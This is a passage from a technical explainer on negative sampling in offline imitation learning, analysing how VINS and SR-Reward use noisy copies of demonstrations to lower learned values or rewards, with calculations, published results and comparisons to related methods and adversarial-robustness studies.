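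The theorem also assumes that the cloned policy, the dynamics, the value functions and the map from a state to its nearest demonstrated neighbour are all *Lipschitz*, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Grasping can violate this assumption for the dynamics, because a millimetre's difference in position can determine whether the cube rises with the gripper. A demonstrated path that doubles back violates it for the nearest-neighbour map. Halfway between the two arms of the path, a tiny sideways movement switches the nearest demonstrated state from one early in the route to one near the end, which has a much higher value. A policy that follows the values may then head for the later arm and get stuck if there is a wall in between. Even the expert's value function is not strictly Lipschitz when the reward is −1 per step. Luo and colleagues suggest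 a similar reward that also penalises large actions.

The remaining assumptions concern accuracy. The cloned policy may be wrong by at most $\delta_\pi$ on demonstrated states, and the dynamics model by at most $\delta_M$ near them. The proof then needs

$$\zeta \ge L_c\varepsilon + \delta_\pi + L_\pi\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda \ge \frac{2L_e L_\Pi L_M\,\zeta + 2\delta_V + 2L_V\delta_M}{(1-c)\,\varepsilon}$$

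where $L_\pi$, $L_e$, $L_\Pi$, $L_M$ and $L_V$ are the Lipschitz constants of the cloned policy, the expert's value, the nearest-neighbour map, the dynamics and the learned value. The first inequality ensures that the search includes the corrective action. The second makes the penalty for distance steep enough to outweigh any other advantage of a state further from the path, such as being closer to the goal.

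These inequalities follow the proof in the 2019 preprint rather than its theorem statement. The theorem has $L_\pi$ where the proof has $L_\pi\varepsilon$, so it requires a much wider search than necessary. The preprint also uses one constant for both $L_e$ and $L_V$. With a single constant, the second inequality is impossible to satisfy even for a straight path and an action that adds to the position, because the learned value has a slope of at least $\lambda$ away from the path. Using two constants fixes this, because the first term requires only the expert's slope.

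The slope of the learned value also limits how inaccurate the dynamics model can be. If we ignore $\delta_V$, then $L_V$ is at least $\lambda$, so the second inequality can hold only if $\delta_M < (1-c)\varepsilon/2$. For example, if the gripper has to stay within 1 centimetre of the path and each correction halves its distance, the model has to predict the next position to within 2.5 millimetres. A steeper penalty cannot compensate for a worse model, because it also magnifies the effect of prediction errors.

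If the model is less accurate than this, the policy may choose an action that only appears to lead back to the path. Because the model learns only from the demonstrations, this risk grows with distance from them.

### Results on robot tasks

Luo and colleagues tested VINS on a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to reach a point, pick up a box and carry it to a target, or push a box to a target. The demonstrations were successful attempts by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. With ten demonstrations, VINS succeeded in 99.3% of reaching trials and behavioural cloning in 98.6%, so that task was too easy to be informative. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs for the harder tasks.

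| Task and number of demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | VINS without negative samples | VINS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, 100 | 66.8% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Pick, 200 | 82.0% | 71.6% | 84.0% |
| Push, 100 | 37.3% | 29.3% | 44.0% |
| Push, 200 | 51.3% | 38.7% | 55.2% |

Without negative samples, the value function made the policy worse than the cloned policy it was supposed to improve. The search only covered actions close to the cloned one, so even small adjustments towards falsely high values were harmful. With 100 demonstrations, adding negative samples raised success by 27 percentage points on Pick and 15 on Push. Most of this gain only offset the earlier loss, and the improved policy beat behavioural cloning by 9 and 7 points. With 200 demonstrations, that advantage shrank to 2 and 4 points.

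Other variants confirm that the dynamics model matters. When the policy searched all actions rather than those near the cloned one, its success on Pick with 100 demonstrations fell to 28.5%. Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics raised this to 51.4%. With the search restricted again, the true dynamics gave 76.3%, hardly better than the learned model's 75.7%. So the learned model was good enough near the demonstrated actions but not far from them. In all these tests, the agent trained without further interaction with the environment. When it could practise there, Luo and colleagues dropped the negative samples, since practice supplies real failures.

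VINS did less well in an independent test. Park and Wong (2022), in *Robust Imitation of a Few Demonstrations with a Backwards Model*, trained each method on 5 to 20 demonstrations with nearly identical starting positions and then started the agent elsewhere. VINS succeeded more often than behavioural cloning in two of nine tasks and less often in the other seven. On their version of the picking task, VINS succeeded in 3.4% of trials, compared with 4.1% for behavioural cloning and 17.5% for their own method. Their method learns to predict which states and actions could have led to a demonstrated state, generates short paths back to the demonstrations, and trains the policy to imitate them. Park and Wong suggest that it does better because these paths start further from the demonstrations than a single noisy copy of a state would. Like VINS, their method assumes that the agent can always recover.

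The test is hard for VINS, because its guarantee applies only to an agent that starts on a demonstrated state, and the experiments in the VINS paper mostly used 100 or 200 demonstrations. But VINS also did poorly from the original starting positions. In a U-shaped maze, a point-like agent trained with VINS reached the goal from those positions in only 7% of trials, compared with 96% for behavioural cloning. The maze's shape may be part of the reason, since late sections of the route are just across a wall from early ones, but Park and Wong did not test this explanation.

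## Perturbed negative samples with decaying target rewards

SR-Reward uses the noisy copies to lower a learned reward, rather than a value function, around the expert's states and actions. The method needs only recorded demonstrations, from which a neural network learns a reward based on what the expert does after each state and action. Azad and colleagues reason that caution in the reward will carry over to any value function and policy trained on it.

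### The successor representation

Peter Dayan introduced the *successor representation* in 1993 as a way to describe a state by what tends to follow it. If there are finitely many states and actions, it is a table with a row for each current state-action pair and a column for each future one. The entry is the expected number of future visits, with later visits counting for less:

$$M(s,a,s',a') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\left(\text{the expert is at } (s',a') \text{ after } t \text{ steps from } (s,a)\right)$$

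If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the expert reaches a pair after two steps and never returns to it, the entry for that pair is 0.81.

A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so no table can list all its states. SR-Reward replaces the columns with learned features. An *encoder* network turns the state into a list of numbers $\phi(s)$. Its last layer is a ReLU, so none of the numbers is negative, and the method rescales them to add up to 1. It then appends the action, unchanged, to form $\phi(s,a)$. A second network takes this longer list and outputs a vector $M(s,a)$, which should satisfy a Bellman equation with the features in place of the reward:

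$$M(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[M(s',a')\right]$$

Each entry of $M(s,a)$ is then the discounted sum of one feature, or of one motor command, over the expert's future. For example, if one feature is large whenever the gripper is closed, its entry is large in states where the expert will soon close the gripper and keep it closed.

The network learns from recorded sequences of a state, an action, the next state and the next action. The Bellman loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, with the right-hand side held fixed. Because the next action comes from the demonstration, the policy being trained does not affect the vector. The reward and the policy can therefore learn in the same loop without competing as they do in adversarial methods.

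The encoder also has a separate training task, in which a third network predicts the next state's features from the current features and the action. The encoder can make this prediction always right by giving every state the same features, but those features are useless. Researchers call this *collapse*, and *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) reports that it often happens when the usual methods learn successor features from images. Azad and colleagues use numerical states, so the finding may not carry over to their experiments. Collapse would be harmful here because SR-Reward relies partly on the features to measure how far a noisy copy has moved.

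### Whether the reward counts the expert's visits

The reward is the length of the vector:

$$r(s,a) = \lVert M(s,a)\rVert_2$$

Azad and colleagues interpret this length as a measure of how often the expert visits the pair $(s,a)$. Their intuition is that each entry is an expected total of one feature, so combining the entries should give something like a visit count. They also relate the successor representation to the *occupancy measure*, which is the expected discounted number of times the expert visits a pair during an attempt. If $M$ is averaged over the expert's possible starting pairs, the column for $(s',a')$ gives the occupancy of $(s',a')$.

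The derivation is correct, but it concerns a column of the table, which shows how often the expert arrives at a pair. The reward is the length of a row, which shows where the expert goes after that pair.

A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the arm passes through a series of distinct states, each visited once, and then holds the cube still at the goal forever. Give every state its own feature, leave out the actions, and set $\gamma$ to 0.9. For a state $k$ steps before the goal, the squared length of the row is

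$$\lVert M\rVert_2^2 = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{2t} + \left(\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\right)^2$$

The row's length is 4.1 ten steps before the goal, 6.2 five steps before it and 10 at the goal. The expert visits the first two states equally often, yet the reward is about 50% higher in the second. The entries of each row add up to 10, so the length depends on how concentrated the expert's future is. It is greatest where the expert will stay in one place and smallest where the expert will pass through many states. The same reasoning applies to SR-Reward's learned features, which also add up to 1 at every step.

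This may be a better reward for manipulation than a visit count. It rises as the arm approaches the place where the demonstrations come to rest, so it signals progress at every step. It would give little information about progress in a task such as running, where the expert repeats the same cycle of movements without coming to rest.

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2018), in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*, linked the size of the vector to visit counts while the vector is still being learned. They wanted a bonus that sends an agent to states it has rarely visited. If all entries start at zero and grow with each update, a small vector indicates few visits. Suppose the entry for the current state should be 1 and each visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The entry is 0.1 after one visit, 0.65 after ten and 0.995 after fifty, so states with 50 and 5,000 visits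 are almost indistinguishable. Machado and colleagues call this behaviour transient.

SR-Reward trains for a million steps with 128 pairs per step. Even with half a million recorded pairs, the network would see each one about 256 times, so differences in visit counts have plenty of time to fade. A neural network also starts with outputs that are not all zero, and an update for one state changes its output for others, whereas a table starts at zero everywhere and changes only for the states it has seen.

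Appending actions further weakens the link between the reward and how often the expert visits a state. Motor commands can be positive or negative, so steady pushing in one direction builds up a large total, while alternating pushes cancel out. The commands can also outweigh the features, because a single state's feature vector has length at most 1, while a vector of six motor commands between −1 and 1 can have a length of about 2.4. Expressing the commands in different units would change the reward even though the expert would visit the same states just as often.

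The length can still be a useful reward, but the Bellman loss constrains it only on recorded pairs, so that loss alone gives no reason to expect low rewards elsewhere. SR-Reward has to use negative samples to lower the rewards there.

### How the noisy copies get their targets

At each training step, the algorithm takes a recorded state and action and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to every coordinate of both. It passes the noisy state through the encoder and computes a decay factor from the distance between the original and the copy:

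$$\alpha = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(s,a)-\phi(\tilde s,\tilde a)\rVert_2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\tilde s$ and $\tilde a$ are the noisy state and action, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the factor falls. It equals 1 when the copy is identical to the original and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The target for the copy is the original's reward multiplied by this factor, and the loss is the squared error:

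$$\mathcal{L}_{neg} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(\tilde s,\tilde a) - \alpha\, r(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

If a recorded pair has a reward of 0.8 and the decay factor is 0.5, training moves the copy's reward towards 0.4. The algorithm adds this loss, without weights, to the Bellman loss, the encoder's prediction loss and a penalty on rewards above 1. It first trains the reward alone for 10,000 steps, then trains the reward and policy together.

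Azad and colleagues call the decay Gaussian, but it is exponential, because the distance in the exponent is not squared. A Gaussian with the same $\sigma$ would be $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$ for a distance $d$. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, a copy at distance 0.1 keeps 95% of the reward under the Gaussian and 33% under the exponential. The Gaussian is nearly flat at its peak, while the exponential is steepest there, so the exponential lowers the reward more for slight departures from the demonstrations.

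The published algorithm does not specify whether the negative-sample loss also changes the original's reward. The paper holds the Bellman target fixed during an update, but its text and pseudocode give no such instruction for the target $\alpha\,r(s,a)$. If that target is not fixed, then when the copy's reward is too high, an update pushes it down and pushes the original's reward up $\alpha$ times as strongly, or about three quarters as strongly when $\alpha$ is 0.76. The update could also raise $\alpha$ by making the encoder give the copy and the original more similar features. This would reduce the loss without lowering the copy's reward, and would shrink the distance on which the method depends.

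### Linear and exponential decay

VINS subtracts a multiple of the distance from the original's value, so its target is $V - \lambda d$. This suits a value function, which can output any number, but not the length of a vector, which cannot be negative. If the original has a reward of 1 and $\lambda$ is 3, every copy at a distance of more than a third has a negative target. The loss on these copies stays positive even when the length is zero, and the updates do not fade as the length approaches zero, whereas they would near a target the network could reach. These updates can disturb the rewards of recorded pairs, which depend on the same weights. Linear decay is therefore at a disadvantage in any comparison that uses SR-Reward's vector length.

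Exponential targets avoid the problem because they never fall below zero. But they can only reduce the reward for leaving the data and can't make it negative. This matters if episodes end on success. Suppose the demonstrated route takes 100 steps at a reward of 1 each, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Its return is 63, while a policy that stays slightly off the route forever, at a reward of 0.76 per step, has a return of 76. A linear penalty large enough to make the off-route reward negative would remove the incentive to stay there. VINS also discourages delay with a fixed reward of −1 per step, which SR-Reward lacks.

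Multiplying by a decay factor can also rank a noisy copy of one expert state above another state that the expert visited. In the earlier example, the state at the goal had a reward of 10 and the state five steps before it had 6.2. A noisy copy of the goal state with a decay factor of 0.76 has a target of 7.6. This ranking may be right, because the copy is closer to the goal. But if the noise has moved the cube out of the gripper, the copy is worth less than the earlier state, and its target is too high.

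Luo and colleagues address this trade-off by proving how steep the penalty must be to outweigh any apparent gain from leaving the path. For SR-Reward, the corresponding steepness at the data is $r/\sigma^2$, which is about 0.11 times the reward per unit of distance when $\sigma$ is 3 and 11 times the reward when $\sigma$ is 0.3. Azad and colleagues don't prove how steep it must be. They support the method with experiments and suggest analysing its convergence theoretically in future work.

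### The decay factors that the settings produce

The paper gives values of $\beta$ and $\sigma$ for three groups of simulated tasks. In the MuJoCo tasks, bodies such as the two-legged HalfCheetah have to run. The Adroit tasks use a robot hand, which in Relocate has to carry a ball to a target. The ManiSkill2 tasks, such as PickCube, use a robot arm.

The figures in the table are calculated from these settings, not measured, and consider noise in the actions alone, with the features unchanged. For $k$ action dimensions, the noise has a typical length of $\sqrt{k}\,\beta$, so the decay factor is about $\exp(-\sqrt{k}\,\beta/\sigma^2)$. The last row assumes eight action dimensions, one for each of the arm's seven joints and one for the gripper.

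| Task | Action dimensions | $\beta$ | $\sigma$ | Length of action noise | Decay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.73 | 0.82 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.45 | 0.76 |
| Ant | 8 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.83 | 0.73 |
| Pen | 24 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.004 |
| Relocate | 30 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| ManiSkill2 arm | 8 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

The same formula therefore lowers the target reward of noisy copies mildly in the running tasks and almost to zero in the hand tasks. A typical noisy copy keeps about three quarters of its original's reward in HalfCheetah but about a five-hundredth in Relocate, where the training target is close to a simple label of "not the expert".

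Changes in the state matter much less in the running tasks. The features are non-negative and add up to 1, so two states differ most when each puts all its weight on a different feature. The distance between them is then $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which gives a decay factor of 0.855 when $\sigma$ is 3. If the action is unchanged, the target therefore keeps at least 85.5% of the reward, even when the robot is upside down or its joints are in positions that no demonstration contains. Adding this largest possible feature change to the typical action noise in HalfCheetah lowers the factor only from 0.76 to 0.73.

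So in these tasks the penalty depends mostly on how unusual the action is, the reverse of what Luo and colleagues recommended. In the hand and arm tasks, $\sigma$ is small enough for the state to affect the penalty too, and a feature distance of 0.1 reduces the reward to 33%. But an unusual state may not reach even that distance, because the encoder learned its features from demonstrations and may not separate states that are absent from them.

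Noise of this size also produces actions that the robot cannot take. HalfCheetah's six motor commands each lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Even if all the recorded commands were 0, at least one noisy command would fall outside the range in 90% of copies. The published algorithm does not include a clipping step. Without one, most of the negative samples for HalfCheetah train the reward function on impossible actions. Clipping would keep the copies closer to their originals and make the decay milder than the table suggests.

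### Choosing the noise and the decay

Azad and colleagues' rule for choosing the settings on a new task is to compute the standard deviation of every state and action coordinate in the demonstrations, set $\beta$ to approximately the median, and set $\sigma$ to between 3 and 7 times $\beta$. The noise should resemble the natural variation in the expert's behaviour, and the decay should distinguish a noisy copy from an original without removing the reward of a copy that differs only slightly.

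Setting $\beta$ this way requires only the demonstrations, which is an advantage when no one can measure the true reward. But a fixed ratio between $\sigma$ and $\beta$ does not produce a fixed amount of decay. If $\sigma = c\beta$, the decay factor for action noise is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{k}}{c^2\beta}\right)$$

which still depends on $\beta$. HalfCheetah and Relocate both use a ratio of 3, but $\beta$ is ten times smaller in Relocate, so the exponent is ten times larger even before the extra action dimensions count. The result also depends on units. Suppose an engineer rescaled all the actions to be ten times larger and applied the rule again. The distance and $\sigma$ would both grow tenfold and $\sigma^2$ a hundredfold, so the decay would become much weaker although the behaviour was the same.

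A true Gaussian would not have this problem, because its factor would be $\exp(-k/2c^2)$, which does not contain $\beta$. At a ratio of 3, it would give 0.72 for HalfCheetah and 0.19 for Relocate instead of 0.76 and 0.002. The rule therefore suits the Gaussian decay the paper names better than the decay it uses.

The ManiSkill2 settings depart from the rule by making $\sigma$ ten times $\beta$. For an arm with eight action dimensions, this ratio gives a decay factor of 0.39, compared with about 0.00003 for a ratio of 3 and 0.15 for a ratio of 7. The noisy copies therefore keep far more of their reward than the rule would allow.

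Azad and colleagues also trained policies with a grid of values for $\beta$ and $\sigma$ on StackCube, a ManiSkill2 task in which the arm places one cube on another. They used SparseQL, one of the two offline reinforcement learning algorithms in their experiments. Performance tended to fall when $\beta$ was high, which they attribute to negative samples that lie too far from the demonstrations. It also tended to fall when $\sigma$ was high, because originals and copies then receive similar rewards. The second result suggests that the difference in reward matters. But the search covered only one task, and the calculations above suggest that its results should not be applied to tasks with different units or more action dimensions.

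### Noisy copies in the policy's training data

Besides using the negative samples to shape the reward, the algorithm adds them to the batch on which the policy and the critic train. Each copy has a noisy state, a noisy action and a reduced reward, but keeps the original's next state. This transition is invented, since nobody has observed the robot moving from that noisy state to that next state.

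Some of these transitions are physically impossible. If PickCube records positions in metres, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 can place the cube 3 centimetres from the closed fingers. In the invented transition, the cube is back between them one step later.

This has a large effect on what the critic learns. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so that following the expert forever is worth 100. For a noisy copy in HalfCheetah, the critic's target is the reduced reward plus the discounted value of a normal next state:

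$$0.76 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99.76$$

In Relocate the target is about 99.0, even though the copy has lost nearly all its immediate reward. A policy that stayed off the data at the same rewards would earn only 76 in HalfCheetah and 0.2 in Relocate. The invented transitions thus treat each deviation as if it corrects itself at the next step, so much of the reduction in reward does not reach the value function. VINS avoids this by lowering the value of the noisy state directly, without assuming where the robot goes next.

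The noisy copies may also help the policy in a way that has little to do with rewards. SparseQL and f-DVL, the other algorithm in the paper, learn largely by imitating the actions in the batch, giving more weight to those that seem better. Because the noise in the actions averages out to zero, a policy that imitates many noisy actions near one recorded state learns to take roughly the expert's action there, provided the copies have similar weights. This resembles behavioural cloning on slightly altered states, which can make a policy less sensitive to small disturbances. However, SparseQL's design relies on using only actions from the dataset, and the copies introduce actions that the expert never took.

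An engineer could test these explanations by training the reward function on the negative samples but leaving them out of the policy's batch. If the benefit disappeared, it would have come from the policy's altered training data rather than from the lower rewards.

### Fixed labels and direct distances

Other imitation methods produce low rewards away from the demonstrations without training a network on decaying targets. The simplest is SQIL, which Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine presented in 2020. It gives each demonstrated step a reward of 1 and each of the agent's own steps a reward of 0, and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on an equal mixture of both kinds of step.

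SQIL has no reward network for a policy to exploit, and it gives zero reward to states that the agent actually reaches, with their real consequences. But this reward doesn't depend on how far the agent is from expert behaviour. An agent that copies the expert perfectly still gets 0 for its own steps, so the average reward for expert behaviour drops to one half. A decaying target can give a near miss more reward than a bad failure, although with Relocate's settings most of that difference disappears. SQIL also requires the agent to act in the environment during training, whereas SR-Reward can make its negative samples from the demonstrations alone.

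Another approach computes the reward directly from the distance to the demonstrations. For each step in a larger unlabelled dataset, SEABO, which Jiafei Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2024, finds the closest demonstrated step and gives a reward that decays exponentially with the distance between the two. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (2023) describes OTR, which matches the steps of a whole recorded attempt to those of a demonstration so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Each step's reward therefore also depends on how well the rest of the attempt fits.

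A reward calculated directly from distance to the data cannot rise again far from the data, whereas a neural network's output might. SR-Reward trains its network only on demonstrations and noisy copies around them, so it must extrapolate beyond them. The direct methods still depend on a sensible measure of distance. If the cube's position is one coordinate among forty, an arm that makes all the right movements without the cube can be very close to a demonstration.

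A high reward for being close to demonstrated states can also lead a policy to stop at a convenient one and collect the reward repeatedly. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL; Dadashi et al., 2020) addresses this by giving each demonstrated step a limited weight, which the agent uses up by matching that step. An agent that stays in one place exhausts the nearby steps and is then compared with more distant ones, so its reward falls. SR-Reward has no such limit, and its vector length may be greatest where the expert comes to rest.

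These direct methods need behaviour other than the demonstrations, either from an unlabelled dataset, as in SEABO and OTR, or from the agent's own attempts, as in PWIL. If the demonstrations were the only data, every step would be its own nearest neighbour at a distance of zero. SEABO would then give every step the same reward, so the rewards could not guide the policy. SR-Reward can work with demonstrations alone because its vector length varies along the expert's path and its noisy copies serve as the missing examples of failure.

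## What random perturbations cover and what they miss

Gaussian noise is an easy way to generate artificial failures, and engineers can use it without knowing how a policy might fail. But in a task with dozens of dimensions, it reaches only a small part of the space around each demonstration. The calculations in this section mostly use the published settings for Relocate, which has 30 action dimensions and noise with a standard deviation $\beta$ of 0.1. They describe only the noise and the training targets, not how a trained network behaves.

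### A thin shell around each recorded action

In Relocate, the noisy copies form a thin shell around the recorded action, with almost none inside it. Their typical distance from the action is 0.55, and that distance varies by only about $\beta/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.07, a spread that barely depends on the number of dimensions. Only about one copy in 100,000 lands within half the typical distance.

The decay formula defines a target for every distance from the recorded action, but the network is trained on targets at almost only one distance, that of the shell at 0.55. The formula would leave 33% of the reward at a distance of 0.1 and 0.2% at 0.55. If the network interpolated linearly between the recorded action and the shell, it would leave 82% at 0.1, so the policy would lose much less reward for a small departure than it would under the formula.

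Outside the shell the network has to extrapolate, and because SR-Reward computes reward as the length of a vector, the reward could rise again there. Suppose every entry of the vector shrinks linearly with distance and reaches zero at the shell. If the network continues these trends further out, as Xu and colleagues' results suggest it might, the entries change sign and grow in magnitude. At a distance of 1.1 the vector is as long as it was at the start, and the reward has fully recovered. There is some evidence against this, since the learned return kept falling when Azad and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to expert trajectories in Relocate.

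The shell is relatively thicker in tasks with fewer dimensions. In Hopper, which has three action dimensions and a $\beta$ of 1, noisy copies land about 1.6 from the original, give or take 0.7. In larger tasks, engineers can fill the gap inside the shell by drawing a new noise level for each copy. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, did this when training image classifiers on noisy pictures, with levels spread evenly between zero and a maximum. With a maximum of 0.1 in Relocate, about half the copies would land within 0.27 of the original. Varying the noise level covers more distances, but it does not improve the coverage of directions.

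### Random directions and the worst direction

Noise spreads over all directions, while a policy that maximises the reward moves in whichever direction raises it most. In two dimensions, random noise points within 30 degrees of a given direction one time in six, but in 30 dimensions it does so only about one time in six billion. Luo et al. and Azad et al. use two-dimensional mazes as illustrations, which make the noise seem to cover more than it does in a robot task.

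The noise has a standard deviation of only $\beta$ along any single direction. Suppose the reward function wrongly gives a high reward to every action beyond a certain point in one direction. The table shows how likely a noisy copy is to land beyond that point. If the dataset has half a million recorded pairs, training makes about 256 noisy copies of each.

| Distance to the false peak | Chance for one copy | Expected number among 256 copies |
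|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (3 standard deviations) | 1 in 740 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 (5 standard deviations) | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.00007 |
| 1.0 (10 standard deviations) | about 1 in $10^{23}$ | practically 0 |

The peak at 0.5 is closer to the recorded action than a typical noisy copy is, yet noisy copies almost never land on it. These chances are also overestimates, because they assume that the peak fills all the space beyond that point. If it filled only a ball of radius 0.2, fewer than four copies in a billion would land inside, wherever the ball was.

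A network does not need a sample at every point, because what it learns in some directions affects its output in others. But an error in one direction hardly changes the loss. Suppose a reward starts at 1 and falls with the square of the distance, reaching 0 at a distance of 0.55. If it instead rises at the same rate along one of the 30 directions, the reward at 0.55 in that direction is 2 rather than 0. Yet the squared difference between the two reward functions, averaged over the noisy copies, is only 0.013. Training may eventually remove such an error, but the error adds little to the loss compared with the reward a policy could gain by exploiting it.

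Researchers have studied this gap in image classifiers, where an *adversarial example* is an image altered slightly to make the classifier wrong. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that linear classifiers withstand random noise about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than the smallest adversarial change, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier that is wrong on 1% of noisy copies of an image when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Its nearest error is 0.23 away from the original. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a small colour image, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times further. The neural networks they tested followed roughly the same relationship.

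Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a related bound. If a flat decision boundary lies at distance $\epsilon$ and random changes fill a ball of radius $\delta$ evenly, the chance that a change crosses the boundary in $n$ dimensions is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

They also trained networks to distinguish pairs of image classes, and found successful attacks on about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images, up to five times as large as the smallest attack they had found. Only 2.6% of the images were misclassified at least once. This is still far more often than the bound allows, which is about $3\times10^{-28}$ per attempt in 3,072 dimensions. Real boundaries are evidently not flat at that scale, so the theorem overstates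 how often random noise misses errors in trained networks.

The closest parallel to negative sampling is training a classifier on noisy inputs. Ford and colleagues found that this made classifiers moderately more resistant to attacks, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement and a large drop in accuracy. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training methods on the same network and images. The attack in the table follows the classifier's gradient for 20 steps, and the random-noise column counts only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added.

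| Training | Correct on clean images | Still correct under random noise | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0.05% |
| With adversarial examples | 83.8% | 99.6% | 49.5% |

Training on random noise gave practically no protection against the attack, while training on adversarial examples protected against both. Ford and colleagues' results differ, possibly because their noise was Gaussian and much larger.

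Linear regression is a useful second comparison because, like a reward function, it outputs a number instead of a class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the extra error a linear regression model must accept to withstand most random changes vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, while the extra error required to withstand the worst change does not. A model can therefore pass a random-noise test with almost no extra error, and passing is weak evidence that it withstands the worst change.

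These results do not prove that every reward function has false peaks nearby. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that even a small set of errors can lie close to many points in a high-dimensional space, but real data may have enough structure to prevent this. A robot policy is also more constrained than someone editing pixels, because it can only reach a state by moving there. The directions that random perturbations miss also matter less in offline training, where the reward function never scores the policy's own behaviour.

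### Different states with the same features

SR-Reward computes the reward from the action and the encoder's features $\phi(s)$. If a strange state has the same features as a familiar one, both get the same reward for the same action. Negative sampling cannot correct this because the distance between their features is zero, which makes the decay factor 1 and the target equal to the reward the network already gives. The loss is therefore zero, so it does not train the encoder to separate the states. VINS measures distance between the states themselves, so its loss stays positive until the network gives the strange state a lower value.

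The encoder's last step makes some collisions unavoidable because it divides the features by their sum, which discards their overall size. For example, raw features of (2, 1, 1) and (20, 10, 10) both become (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Far from the data, the raw features of a ReLU network grow linearly, so their proportions approach constant values. Moving the cube from 5 metres away to 50 could therefore leave the normalised features almost unchanged, and the measured distance would stop growing where it should be largest.

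This can cause trouble even when the features don't match exactly. If a change in the state moves 1% of the total weight from one feature to another, the feature distance is 0.014. The target then keeps 85% of the reward when $\sigma$ is 0.3 and 99.8% when it is 3. A detail that matters only in failures may well affect the features this little, because the encoder trains only on successes. An engineer could check by encoding a few recorded failures and measuring how far their features are from those of the nearest demonstration.

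Luo and colleagues suggest adding noise to a learned representation of camera images instead of to the images themselves. This would avoid grainy pictures, but the noise could only vary what the encoder had kept, so the method would depend even more on the encoder.

### Negatives that could never happen

Independent noise in every coordinate can break relationships that hold in every real state. Suppose the state lists the hand's position relative to the ball, the ball's position relative to the target and the hand's position relative to the target. The third is always the sum of the first two. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, noise makes the third differ from that sum by about 0.17 along each axis, and by more than 0.01 along at least one axis in 99.99% of copies.

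A network could then fit nearly all the negative targets by detecting this inconsistency, without learning where the hand should be. A real failure, such as a hand closing beside the ball, has no such inconsistency, so the network could still give it a high reward. Perturbing joint angles causes the same problem when the state also includes the fingertip positions they determine.

HalfCheetah's out-of-range actions may still help indirectly. Because the network's output varies smoothly, these actions can lower the reward of permitted actions nearby.

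VINS reduces the problem by perturbing fewer coordinates. With a simulator, an engineer could go further by perturbing the joint angles, discarding any that cause collisions, and recomputing the rest of the state. The negatives would then be states the robot can occupy, though it might be unable to reach some of them from its starting position.

### Negatives that are good behaviour

Luo and colleagues advised against penalising unseen actions because some of these actions correct mistakes. SR-Reward's decay depends only on distance, so a movement back towards the expert's path gets the same target as a movement of the same size away from it.

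The penalty does not always prevent a correction. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.3, the full reward is 1, and the arm has drifted to a state whose features are 0.05 away from the nearest recorded ones. The target there is 0.574 for repeating the expert's action and 0.456 for a corrective action that differs from it by 0.05. Correcting lowers the reward by 0.118 for one step, but it restores the full reward from the next step, which is 0.426 more per step than staying off course.

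The balance is worse in the running tasks, where $\sigma$ is 3 and the state hardly affects the target. If the features are 0.1 away and the correction requires an action that differs by 1, the correction loses 0.095 of reward and gains only 0.011 per step, so it takes about nine steps to make up the loss. A robot that is about to fall may not have nine steps, and the reward function gives it little incentive to recover with an unusual action.

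Noise can also turn a good state into another good one. Carrying the cube a centimetre higher over an empty table is just as good as following the recorded path, but the negative-sample loss lowers its reward. The policy may then abandon a good option for lack of data, which is Rashidinejad and Tian's Type II reward hacking. Azad and colleagues argue that noisy copies rarely overlap with the demonstrations, because the demonstrations fill a small part of a high-dimensional space, but the demonstrations also leave out plenty of good behaviour.

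Where noisy copies overlap with demonstrations, their targets conflict. If a region contains equal numbers of recorded pairs with a target of 1 and noisy copies with a target of 0.8, a predicted reward of 0.9 minimises the squared error. This lowers the learned reward most where the expert's behaviour varied most, which is often where variation was harmless.

### Noise on text

Gaussian noise can move a robot arm by a millimetre, but a written response can't be changed by such a small step. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a token, and the size of an edit has little to do with its effect on quality, since one wrong digit can ruin a solution and replacing 30 words with synonyms may leave it as good as before.

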